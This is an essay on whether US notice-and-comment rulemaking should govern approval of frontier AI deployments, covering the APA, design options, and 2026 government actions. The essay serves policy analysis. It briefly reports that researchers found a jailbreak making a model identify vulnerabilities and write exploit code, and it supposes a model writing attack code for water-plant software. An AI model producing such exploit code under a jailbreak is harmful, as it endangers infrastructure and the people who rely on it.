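# Notice-and-comment rulemaking as a model for approving frontier AI deployments

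## How notice-and-comment works and how it could apply to an AI model

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the procedure by which US federal agencies make most of their binding regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, the public comments on it, and the agency then issues a final rule with its reasons, which opponents can challenge in court. The procedure comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which President Truman signed on June 11, 1946, according to the guide *Administrative Procedure Act* from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. Agencies usually issue more than 3,000 final rules a year, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013), on matters from the timing of bridge openings to arsenic in drinking water. A few statutes call for formal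 rulemaking, which is close to a trial, but agencies rarely use it (Garvey, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*, 2017).

Since 2023, a number of researchers, executives and legislators have proposed an approval requirement for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Companies would need government permission before deploying such a model, which means making it available to outside users, either through an online service or by releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Whether the public would get to comment first, and on what, depends on how American administrative law classifies that permission.

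Suppose Congress has created an AI agency, and a company has trained a frontier model called Heron that it wants to sell through an online service.

### The procedure in order

An agency can regulate only under a power that Congress has given it by statute. The Congressional Research Service uses toxic chemicals as its example. After lethal releases in Bhopal, India, and in West Virginia, Congress passed a law in 1986 that made certain plants report the amounts of toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency then wrote the regulations, and used its authority to add more than 300 substances to those that Congress had listed. The statute also determines what the agency has to prove. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration must show that a chemical poses a "significant risk", and that its new limit would substantially reduce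 that risk, before it could issue a health standard. If courts read an AI statute the same way, the agency would have to meet that burden before it could hold Heron to any test.

Mark and Scher (2025), two researchers at AI safety organisations, concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that no statute gave a federal agency the power to restrict the release of frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can set voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have wanted clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that an approval requirement for AI would raise such a question. In their view, Congress would not have to spell out each measure, but it would have to make plain that the agency's authority included control over model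 releases. They allow that emergency powers might cover a true emergency, but a standing system of approvals would go well beyond that.

Once it has legal authority, the agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under Executive Order 12866, a White House office also reviews significant rules. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires the notice to give the time, place and nature of the proceedings, cite the agency's legal authority, and either set out the terms or substance of the proposed rule or describe the subjects and issues involved. Under that wording alone, the AI agency could invite comment on "tests for biological weapons risk" without publishing the tests. That would be unwise, because courts have since required agencies to permit meaningful participation, and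 outsiders can say little of use about a test they have not seen.

The comment period comes next, and the APA sets no minimum length for it. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) acknowledged this and presumed that agencies would give "reasonable notice". Agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. Mark and Scher put the ordinary range at 30 to 60 days, with as many as 180 for complex rules. Section 553 does set a 30-day minimum, but it applies to the wait between a final rule's publication and its effective date.

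All "interested persons" may take part. For a rule on frontier models, they would include Heron's developer, its competitors, a virologist, a hospital that relies on AI software or a worried parent. The agency must accept written data, views or arguments. Hearings are optional unless another statute requires them.

The agency's duty to commenters has changed more since 1946 than any other part of the procedure. Section 553 does not mention replies. It requires the agency to consider the relevant matter presented and to include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. In 1947 the Department of Justice read those words literally. It said that agencies did not have to make findings of fact or write an elaborate analysis, and that they could rely on their own files and experience as well as on the comments. Courts later required much more. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers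 Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. By *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Court could state as settled law that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments.

An agency must respond only to significant comments. Mark and Scher overstate the burden when they write, citing a legal information website, that the agency must respond to all comments. Suppose a laboratory showed that the proposed weapons test misses models that refuse a dangerous question in English but answer it in another language. The AI agency would have to respond to that point, but it would not have to write a separate answer to each of ten thousand copies of a form letter.

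*Perez* also limited the procedures judges can add. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, had required agencies to take comments before significantly revising an interpretive rule, which is a statement of how an agency reads existing law. The APA exempts such rules from comment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the lower court had imposed an obligation beyond the Act's "maximum procedural requirements", according to SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* page. Judges can therefore be strict about the reasons an agency gives, but they cannot require public comment where Congress did not.

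The final rule becomes binding 30 days after the agency publishes it. Section 553 waives this wait for some rules, including one that "relieves a restriction". Changing the rule later is no quicker than making it. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from the law school's environmental and energy programme, explains that agencies must generally use the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as they used to issue it. If the weapons test went out of date, the agency would have to propose a new one and take comments again. Anyone may petition the agency to do so, but the Department of Justice read the Act as not obliging the agency to start a rulemaking in response.

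The last stage, if someone sues, is court review. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes a strong presumption that people harmed by a final agency action can challenge it in court. According to Harvard EELP's summary of the case law, an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and rights or obligations follow from the decision. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court then asks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and gave a reasoned explanation. It judges this on the administrative record, which is the evidence and comments the agency had before it. If the agency fails, the court can vacate the rule, so it no longer has legal effect.

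### Rules and orders

All of that applies to rules. Permission to release Heron would normally be something else.

The APA divides most agency actions into rules and orders, both defined in section 551, which is also in the National Archives text. A rule is an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is a final disposition in any matter other than rulemaking, "but including licensing". A licence is any permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". A requirement that every frontier model pass the weapons test before deployment is a rule. A decision that Heron has passed and may go on sale is a licence, and therefore an order. Section 553 governs only rulemaking, so the APA requires no public comment on the decision about Heron. Some statutes require an agency to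 decide a case on the record of a hearing, and the APA then prescribes a procedure much like a trial. That procedure is for the parties to the case and gives the general public no right to comment.

The Department of Justice explained the reasoning in 1947. It called rulemaking "essentially legislative" because it concerns policy for the future, and the disputes in it are mostly about what conclusions to draw from the facts. Adjudication, the process that produces an order, concerns the rights and liabilities of particular people. Often the question is whether an applicant belongs to a category that the law has already defined, and the facts themselves may be in sharp dispute. Public argument is more useful for setting policy than for deciding whether a given pilot has met the conditions for a certificate. The department lists airman certificates and radio licences as typical licensing cases.

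Approval of a frontier model fits this division badly. Part of the decision resembles the pilot's certificate, because someone compares Heron's test results with the agency's standard. But if the standard is loose, or Heron can do things the standard's drafters did not foresee, then whoever decides whether to license Heron is also making policy about how much risk the country will accept from models like it.

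The boundary is not sharp. A rule can have "particular applicability", which the Department of Justice's manual on the Act took to mean that an agency can make a rule for one named company. Its examples were the rates that the Federal Power Commission set for a single utility and the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval of one corporation's reorganisation. The manual also acknowledged that the definitions of "rule" and "license" overlap, since both include the word "approval". In doubtful cases, it proposed considering the statute's purpose and the factors that the agency has to weigh. The manual is the executive branch's reading and does not bind courts, but ACUS calls it the principal guide to the structure and intent of the Act. This reading leaves Congress a choice about where in the process the public can comment.

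### Three designs, applied to Heron

**The public could comment on general standards only.** The AI agency proposes a rule for all frontier models, for example that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power must pass listed tests and that its developer must secure the weights against theft. The public comments on the proposal, the agency answers the significant points, and the rule takes effect. Heron's developer later files an application with its test results. Agency staff check the application against the rule and grant or refuse a licence. Outsiders have no right to see the application or argue about it.

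If Congress created an approval requirement and added nothing about procedure, this is roughly what the APA would produce by default. Mark and Scher expect this because they think criteria for certifying models would count as substantive rules of general applicability, which ordinarily require the agency to take comments. The public's influence ends when the standard is final. Suppose Heron is unusually good at directing other AI agents, and the rule has no test for that. A researcher who notices can petition for a new rule or write a letter, but the agency may lawfully license Heron in the meantime.

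**Comment on each model.** Heron's approval is still a licence, but the agency takes public comment before deciding whether to grant it. The agency publishes the application, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, accepts comments for a set period, and issues its decision with replies to the significant comments. The APA neither requires nor forbids comment on individual products. Congress could require it by statute, or the agency could adopt it as its own practice. After *Perez*, there is little reason to expect courts to require it.

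Because section 553 would not apply automatically, the drafters could not rely on the APA and seventy years of case law to fill gaps in the statute. They would have to specify how long the comment period lasts, how much of the safety evidence the developer must disclose, and whether the agency must answer comments or only read them. Updates would be harder to handle because the APA's definition of licensing includes amending, modifying and conditioning a licence as well as granting one. AI companies revise their models often, so a statute that required public comment on "licensing" without qualification could trigger another comment period for every new version of Heron.

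**A rule written for a single product.** Here the agency grants Heron's permission as a rule of particular applicability. It proposes a regulation allowing Heron's developer to offer the model through an online service, on stated conditions, and then follows all the procedures in section 553. This option is attractive because the APA supplies those procedures, including the duty to answer significant comments.

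An agency need not publish its notice in the Federal Register if the persons subject to the rule are named and have been served with it. The Department of Justice illustrated this exception with rates for named carriers and utilities. A rule about Heron binds one named developer, so under the Act's wording the agency could notify only that company, and the public would not be told about a proposal it had a right to comment on. To prevent this, Congress would need to require publication expressly. The waiting period might also not apply, since a rule that exempts Heron from a general ban relieves a restriction and so could take effect at once.

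The more serious problem arises after release. If the permission is a rule, the agency can tighten its conditions or withdraw it only by amending or repealing the rule, which generally requires another round of notice and comment unless an exemption applies. If the permission were a licence, the agency could suspend Heron by order, without a public comment round. Rulemaking would therefore make approval more open but recall slower, which seems a bad trade-off for a technology whose dangers may appear only in use.

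A court might also refuse to call the proceeding rulemaking. If the agency had only compared Heron's scores with an existing standard, this would look like adjudication. The agency would have a stronger claim to be making a rule if the statute told it to weigh broad considerations, such as the model's benefits against the risk of catastrophe, because these resemble the judgments about rates and reorganisations that the Department of Justice had in mind. The APA's definition of a rule includes approval "for the future" of facilities, appliances and services, and a lawyer could argue that a model sold online is a service. But the phrase appears in a list that begins with rates and wages, so an agency would take a risk by relying on it without clear support from Congress.

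### The approval proposals of 2023 and 2024

The best-known early proposals for an approval requirement date from a time of much weaker models and are no longer current. They covered tests and thresholds at length but included very little about public comment.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version that later writers most often start from. Its many contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper calls for safety standards for frontier models, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply. One such means is a deployment licence, which a developer would get and keep by showing that it met the standards, much as a drug company must properly test a medicine before selling it. The paper also considers licences for development, since a model can be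 stolen or leaked before anyone releases it. It warns, however, that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

They discuss public comment as part of writing the standards. They observe that agencies commonly issue requests for comment on matters such as privacy and cybersecurity, and that setting standards for AI offers a similar opening for wider input. A request for comment is less formal than notice-and-comment rulemaking, because it need not lead to a rule and section 553 does not require the agency to respond to the comments. In a footnote on capture, the tendency of regulation to end up serving the industry it regulates, they also suggest involving a wide array of interest groups in rulemaking. They describe no public step in the deployment licence itself. Of the three designs, theirs is closest to comment on general standards.

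The idea had political support at the time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for AI developers. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) cites both examples and proposes a detailed procedure modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The procedure would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating point operations (a measure of the total arithmetic used in training), a threshold that no model had crossed when Salvador wrote.

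Under this scheme, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration could stop a project at each of several stages. The developer would need authorisation before training began. During training, the developer and the regulator would draw up a "certification basis", with the regulator listing the requirements for that model and the developer planning an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments. If the results met the requirements, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of deployment. A board of independent machine learning experts, the regulator's officials and any consultants the board asked for would oversee most projects.

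In that scheme, the discussion is among the developer, the regulator and the experts. Its certification basis also shows a weakness in inviting public comment on general standards. If the requirements that matter are the ones negotiated for a particular model, the public could comment fully on the general rules and still have no say in most of what decides whether Heron is released.

A year later, Mark and Scher did address the APA directly. They treated public comment mainly as a source of delay in a field where the technology may change before the agency finishes regulating it, and they urged Congress to write exceptions to the Act for AI approvals.

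## The case for approval without public comment

Mark and Scher's complaint about delay leads to the separate position that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release without first taking public comment.

Suppose that ten days before Heron's launch, a government tester finds that the model, prompted in a particular way, writes working attack code for the control software in municipal water plants. If the agency must take comments before refusing a licence, it has to publish its concern. Describing the finding would expose the weakness to attackers before the utilities had repaired it, but if the agency left the finding out, commenters would have nothing to respond to. The people who can judge the evidence are the testers, the developer, the maker of the control software and a few specialists with security clearances, and the agency can consult all of them directly.

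If Heron is already on sale, the public remains exposed to its risks while the agency consults. Announcing a proposed rule can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If the agency proposed to ban the publication of weights for models with strong hacking abilities, a developer who opposed the ban could publish its weights during the comment period, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Courts accepted a milder version of this concern in the 1970s, when they found that advance notice of federal oil-price measures could disrupt the market. Mark and Scher cite those decisions in support of acting without notice. Slow rulemaking may also leave a safety standard out of date by the time it takes effect.

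### What the US government did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government operated something close to a system of approval without public comment, without a new statute and while denying that permission was required.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers in the same 60 days. Under the framework, a company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing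 it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order gives the public no role at any stage. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30-day period ends with release to the partners, although press reports often described it as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model.

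On June 9, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off access for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

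The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit them (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research.

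OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to around 20 companies approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it did this at the government's request. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which OpenAI set for the following day.

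The framework came last. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on August 3 the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, more than ten companies sent representatives to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the testing would not for now extend to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that officials would share the details only with the companies present. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. By then six companies had also signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball described the pledge as a continuation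 of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The speed of recent cases is the best evidence for approval without public comment. The government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release and settled the matter 18 days later. GPT-5.6 went from restricted preview to general sale in 13 days. Both episodes were shorter than the 30 days agencies typically allow for comments alone.

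Whether the government used the speed well is less clear. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones of its own and a competitor's, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also reported that the government's testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the Commerce Department has published no evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, officials took a product away from a very large number of users over a finding that independent researchers could have shown, within a day or two, to be less serious than it looked. A defender of fast action would reply that the mistake lasted 18 days and was reversible, whereas a successful attack on a power grid would not be. That seems a fair defense of the suspension, but it does less to justify keeping the reasons private once the emergency is over.

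The voluntary part of the system is also too weak for this position. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. Someone who thinks officials must be able to stop a release within days should want a statute that gives them that power.

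### The exemptions Mark and Scher want

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI approval system from three sets of procedures.

Supporters of approval without public comment worry about the APA's comment requirement mainly because it would apply to the criteria for approving models. Before proposing a test, the agency would have to gather enough evidence to survive arbitrary-and-capricious review. It would have to repeat that work and the comment round whenever the test went out of date.

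The White House also reviews significant rules, once before the proposal and again before the final rule. Mark and Scher warn that this review alone could take so long that it eliminates any chance to regulate the newest model. Congress can exempt an agency from review explicitly, or in effect exempt it by setting a deadline too short to allow review. A president could also waive the review, because it is required by an executive order, not a statute.

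The last is the Paperwork Reduction Act, which many proposals for AI licensing overlook. An agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more persons needs approval from the White House budget office, which requires separate rounds of public comment and, according to Mark and Scher, takes months. An approval system depends on standard questions about training, testing and security, and a new kind of model would require new questions. The agency would probably need the budget office's approval even though fewer than ten companies may be building frontier models at any one time, because the office's regulations treat any question in a rule of general applicability as reaching ten persons.

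The proposed "exceptions to the APA" could mean exceptions to public comment alone, or to court review as well. Mark and Scher insist that arbitrary-and-capricious review would apply to every aspect of AI regulation, and they count access to a judge among the safeguards that would help a licensing system survive a free-speech challenge. They therefore seem to want to spare the agency the delay of public comment but still make it defend its reasons in court. That is more defensible than a general exemption, but it saves less time, because an agency that expects a lawsuit will still want to collect evidence and write careful explanations before it acts.

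### Exceptions already in the law

An AI agency would not start from nothing, because existing law already lets agencies skip public comment in several situations.

Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function". Mark and Scher think it foreseeable that AI approvals would qualify for this exception. A rule on sharing a model with allied governments or on its use in weapons probably would. A rule on whether Heron's developer may sell to American hospitals is harder to fit within the exception. Nearly every powerful technology has some bearing on national security, and if that were enough, the exception would cover aircraft, chemicals and much of the economy.

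The good-cause exception covers more subjects but sets a stricter test. An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds, and explains in the rule, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Two D.C. Circuit decisions illustrate the exception's scope.

*Jifry v. FAA* (2004) concerned two Saudi pilots who lost their American certificates under rules that let the government revoke a certificate on security grounds. The aviation authorities issued the rules in January 2003 without prior comment, although they had had more than a year since the attacks of September 11, 2001 to ask for it. The court nevertheless accepted that waiting for comments could have left people who posed a security risk with pilots' certificates. An AI agency could make a similar argument about a rule suspending models that help with biological weapons, even if the danger had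 been known for a while.

In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), by contrast, the court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it had good cause to skip public comment. The agency had issued an interim rule that let manufacturers pay a penalty and keep selling diesel engines that missed a pollution limit. Only one company, Navistar, needed the relief, and its competitors sued. The court vacated the rule, finding that a manufacturer's commercial trouble was not an emergency and stressing that judges should read good cause narrowly and accept it only reluctantly.

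The cases suggest that good cause would help an AI agency more with stopping a model than with releasing one. If the agency changed its standards overnight because Heron's developer was about to miss a launch date, it would be in a similar position to the EPA. Relying on the exception is risky even for restrictions. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 Government Accountability Office count showing that agencies issue about a third of their rules without advance notice. But they also note that a federal district court struck down the national mask requirement on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because the health authorities had invoked good cause improperly.

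Export control has the widest exemption. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts what officials do under it from the APA's rules on rulemaking and adjudication, and from its chapter on judicial review. The Act lets the Commerce Department "inform" a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, does not make them public, and often follows them with a public rule. The June 12 directive to Anthropic was also such a letter.

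But an exemption from procedure does not give an agency more power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two novel claims in the letter, that an AI model is an item under export control and that using a model over the internet is an export. For years the department's published opinions had held that remote access to software is not an export when no code or technology changes hands. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The Act also keeps one comment period, in the process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies", and the letter relied on the section that contains this requirement.

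Export control is also limited in practice because it applies to foreigners. The June directive took Fable 5 away from Americans only because Anthropic could not reliably tell them apart from foreign customers. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. As a general approval requirement, export control therefore depends on a gap in record-keeping that companies can close.

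An interim final rule lets an agency act at once and take public comments afterwards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued one in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from evading chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16 and that it took effect on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days from the effective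 date to obtain a licence. BIS would thus have about four weeks after comments close to correct a mistake before that deadline.

An AI agency could use the same method for a new safety test. If researchers discovered in March that models could do something dangerous, the agency could require every developer to test for it in April, and could then revise the test in the summer after hearing criticism. But companies would have to comply before the agency had heard from them, and the APA sets no deadline for replacing the interim version with a final one. Outside export control, the agency would also need good cause or permission from Congress to use this method.

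### China's filing system

China routinely approves generative AI services without seeking public comment on each one. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the filing works as a licence, because the provider cannot open the service to the public until the filing succeeds. The provider sends its documents and test results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and that office passes suitable applications to the central one.

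A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what providers need to test. For example, they need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The regulator publishes the names of the services that pass, and had listed 302 by the end of 2024. Outsiders get no chance to comment on individual services, but they could comment on the measures themselves, which the regulator published in draft in April 2023 and softened before adopting.

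China consulted the public about the general rule but leaves individual decisions to officials, much as the APA would by default. The numbers show that such a system can handle hundreds of products, but they are weak evidence of whether it would catch a dangerous one. The tests are largely about the content of answers, especially political content, and much less about what a model could help someone do. A company that is refused approval also has little chance of review by an independent court.

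### Unpredictability and retaliation

Critics of the American system say that officials with this much discretion will use it to reward friends and punish enemies. In the fullest version of this charge, Just Security argues that secret criteria determine which models are covered, officials and a few large companies choose the trusted partners, and the rules develop outside ordinary rulemaking procedures. Large developers may be content with that, since they have access to the White House that their smaller competitors lack. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and a freedom-of-information lawsuit is now seeking the text.

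The summer's events support the first half of the charge, that the system was unpredictable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the June 26 letter, which reserved the right to change the list of permitted users "at any time". When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later, a White House official told Axios that for GPT-5.6 "no such permission is required or granted". A company planning its next release could not tell from these statements whether it needed approval, and it could not look up the answer. In November, five months after the department had stopped two models by private letter, BIS even removed the entry for AI model weights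 from its published regulations.

The evidence of retaliation is weaker. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. But the complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI had to restrict its model two weeks later. OpenAI did get a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a binding directive after. That difference could reflect hostility, or only the fact that Anthropic's model was already on sale. Unless the government publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and even an honest official cannot disprove the suspicion.

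Supporters of approval without comment can concede most of this and keep their position. In June the standard was unknown, the letter gave no details, and the legal basis was doubtful. A statute could fix all of these problems without a public comment period. Mark and Scher take four safeguards from the case law on licences that affect speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Congress could add written reasons for the applicant, classified where necessary, and regular reports to its own committees. Even Anthropic did not ask for public comment on the evening it lost its two models. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

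They can also argue that comments are poor protection against malice, because an official who wants to hurt a company can collect ten thousand comments and still do it. A judge who can compare the company's treatment with its competitors' and demand an explanation for the difference is a more serious obstacle. But this defence works only if court review survives, and the export-control statute, the model that Washington actually used, removes APA review. An Anthropic customer has sued over the June directive, and Mayer Brown reports that one of the customer's arguments is that the government exceeded its statutory authority. That argument concerns whether the department had the power to act, not whether it had good reasons.

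Clear standards are the hardest of the four safeguards to combine with classified tests, because a developer cannot prepare for a threshold it has not seen, and nobody outside the government can check that two developers faced the same one. The executive order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which helps a company that already has cleared staff and contacts in Washington. Congress could go further by having the agency publish the kinds of capability it looks for, the consequences of finding them and the deadlines for its decisions, while keeping the test items secret. But if those standards are safe to publish, secrecy is no longer a reason to refuse public comments on them. Outside an emergency, the only remaining argument against comments is the time they take.

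## The case for public comment and published reasons before release

Because public comment takes time, its supporters have to show what it achieves. They argue that officials who decide alone, using undisclosed evidence, will miss facts that outsiders know and can easily help friends and hurt enemies. They add that companies will not know how to win approval, and that the people a dangerous model could harm will have no say in its release.

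Public comment and published reasons are separate remedies, and an agency can adopt either without the other. It could publish its standards and explain every decision in writing without inviting public comment. Most critics of what the US government did in 2026 want roughly that, along with access to a court.

### What the critics ask for

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model and that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner objects to a president holding that power alone and using it in secret, and wants Congress to hold hearings, write clear procedures for frontier models, and make any power to restrict them temporary. An administration would have to disclose its actions and answer to a court whatever statute it relied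 on, and Congress might be able to override it. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls for written determinations, strict time limits, and court review, with the burden of proof on the government.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is in charge. It adds that only Congress could create and fund an independent body to test and potentially license models. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which also wants Congress to act, complained the day after the June directive that important decisions seemed disconnected from a "reasoned, transparent, and thorough process".

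Two articles in the law and national security publication Lawfare focus more on how officials reach decisions. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote *AI Governance by Phone Call* after President Trump called off the first signing of the executive order about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the voluntary framework, although they saw that choosing trusted partners would let officials pick winners and losers. They wanted a deliberative process for settling such disputes and thought stable policy would have to come from Congress.

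*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) proposes the most specific design. The Commerce Department's testing centre would be responsible for public standards, and accredited outside assessors would test models by a published method. The National Security Agency would supply classified details of threats in a confidential annex. Developers would have some way to challenge the result. Tillipman would keep the test questions secret because developers would otherwise game them almost immediately.

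Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a narrower demand. The group sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It wants them to disclose the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement.

Conner, the Brennan Center, Protect Democracy and the two Lawfare articles do not call for public comment on each model before release. The case for that further step has to rest on the general theory of administrative law, which supports some of the promised benefits better than others.

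### Knowing what is required

In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objected that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model approved, and that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that approvals had become an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported.

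Outsiders still cannot read the finished framework. On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index sent with the refusal lists the framework as a seven-page document dated July 31, which the government is withholding on national security and other grounds. The index cites a draft executive order from May, also withheld, as the legal authority for the framework.

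Publishing the standard would solve most of this problem, because Heron's developer could run similar tests during training and postpone the launch if the results were bad. The developer only needs to read the standard, so this benefit doesn't depend on public comment. Published decisions would help too, because a company could see how the agency had treated earlier models. The Commerce Department's testing centre had reported completing more than 40 assessments by May. A week after the president signed the order, officials told the centre to stop reporting on them publicly, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites.

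A comment requirement would make standards somewhat more stable, since an agency that must propose a change and wait for replies cannot alter its standard the week before a launch. But a fixed delay between publishing a rule and putting it into effect gives the same warning, and section 553 already requires such a delay for most rules.

The complaint about vague standards would also apply to some laws that critics of the current administration favour. The Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would require AI labs to get permits to work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new department's secretary would have total authority to define that term and could move the threshold over time.

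### Favouritism and retaliation

The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of what secret approvals would allow. An administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and make the Democratic National Committee wait. It could also block one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Some of the conditions for such favoritism already exist. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers donated sizable sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while they lobbied for exemptions from regulation. Companies also had no published criteria to meet, so it made sense for them to build relationships with agencies. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners.

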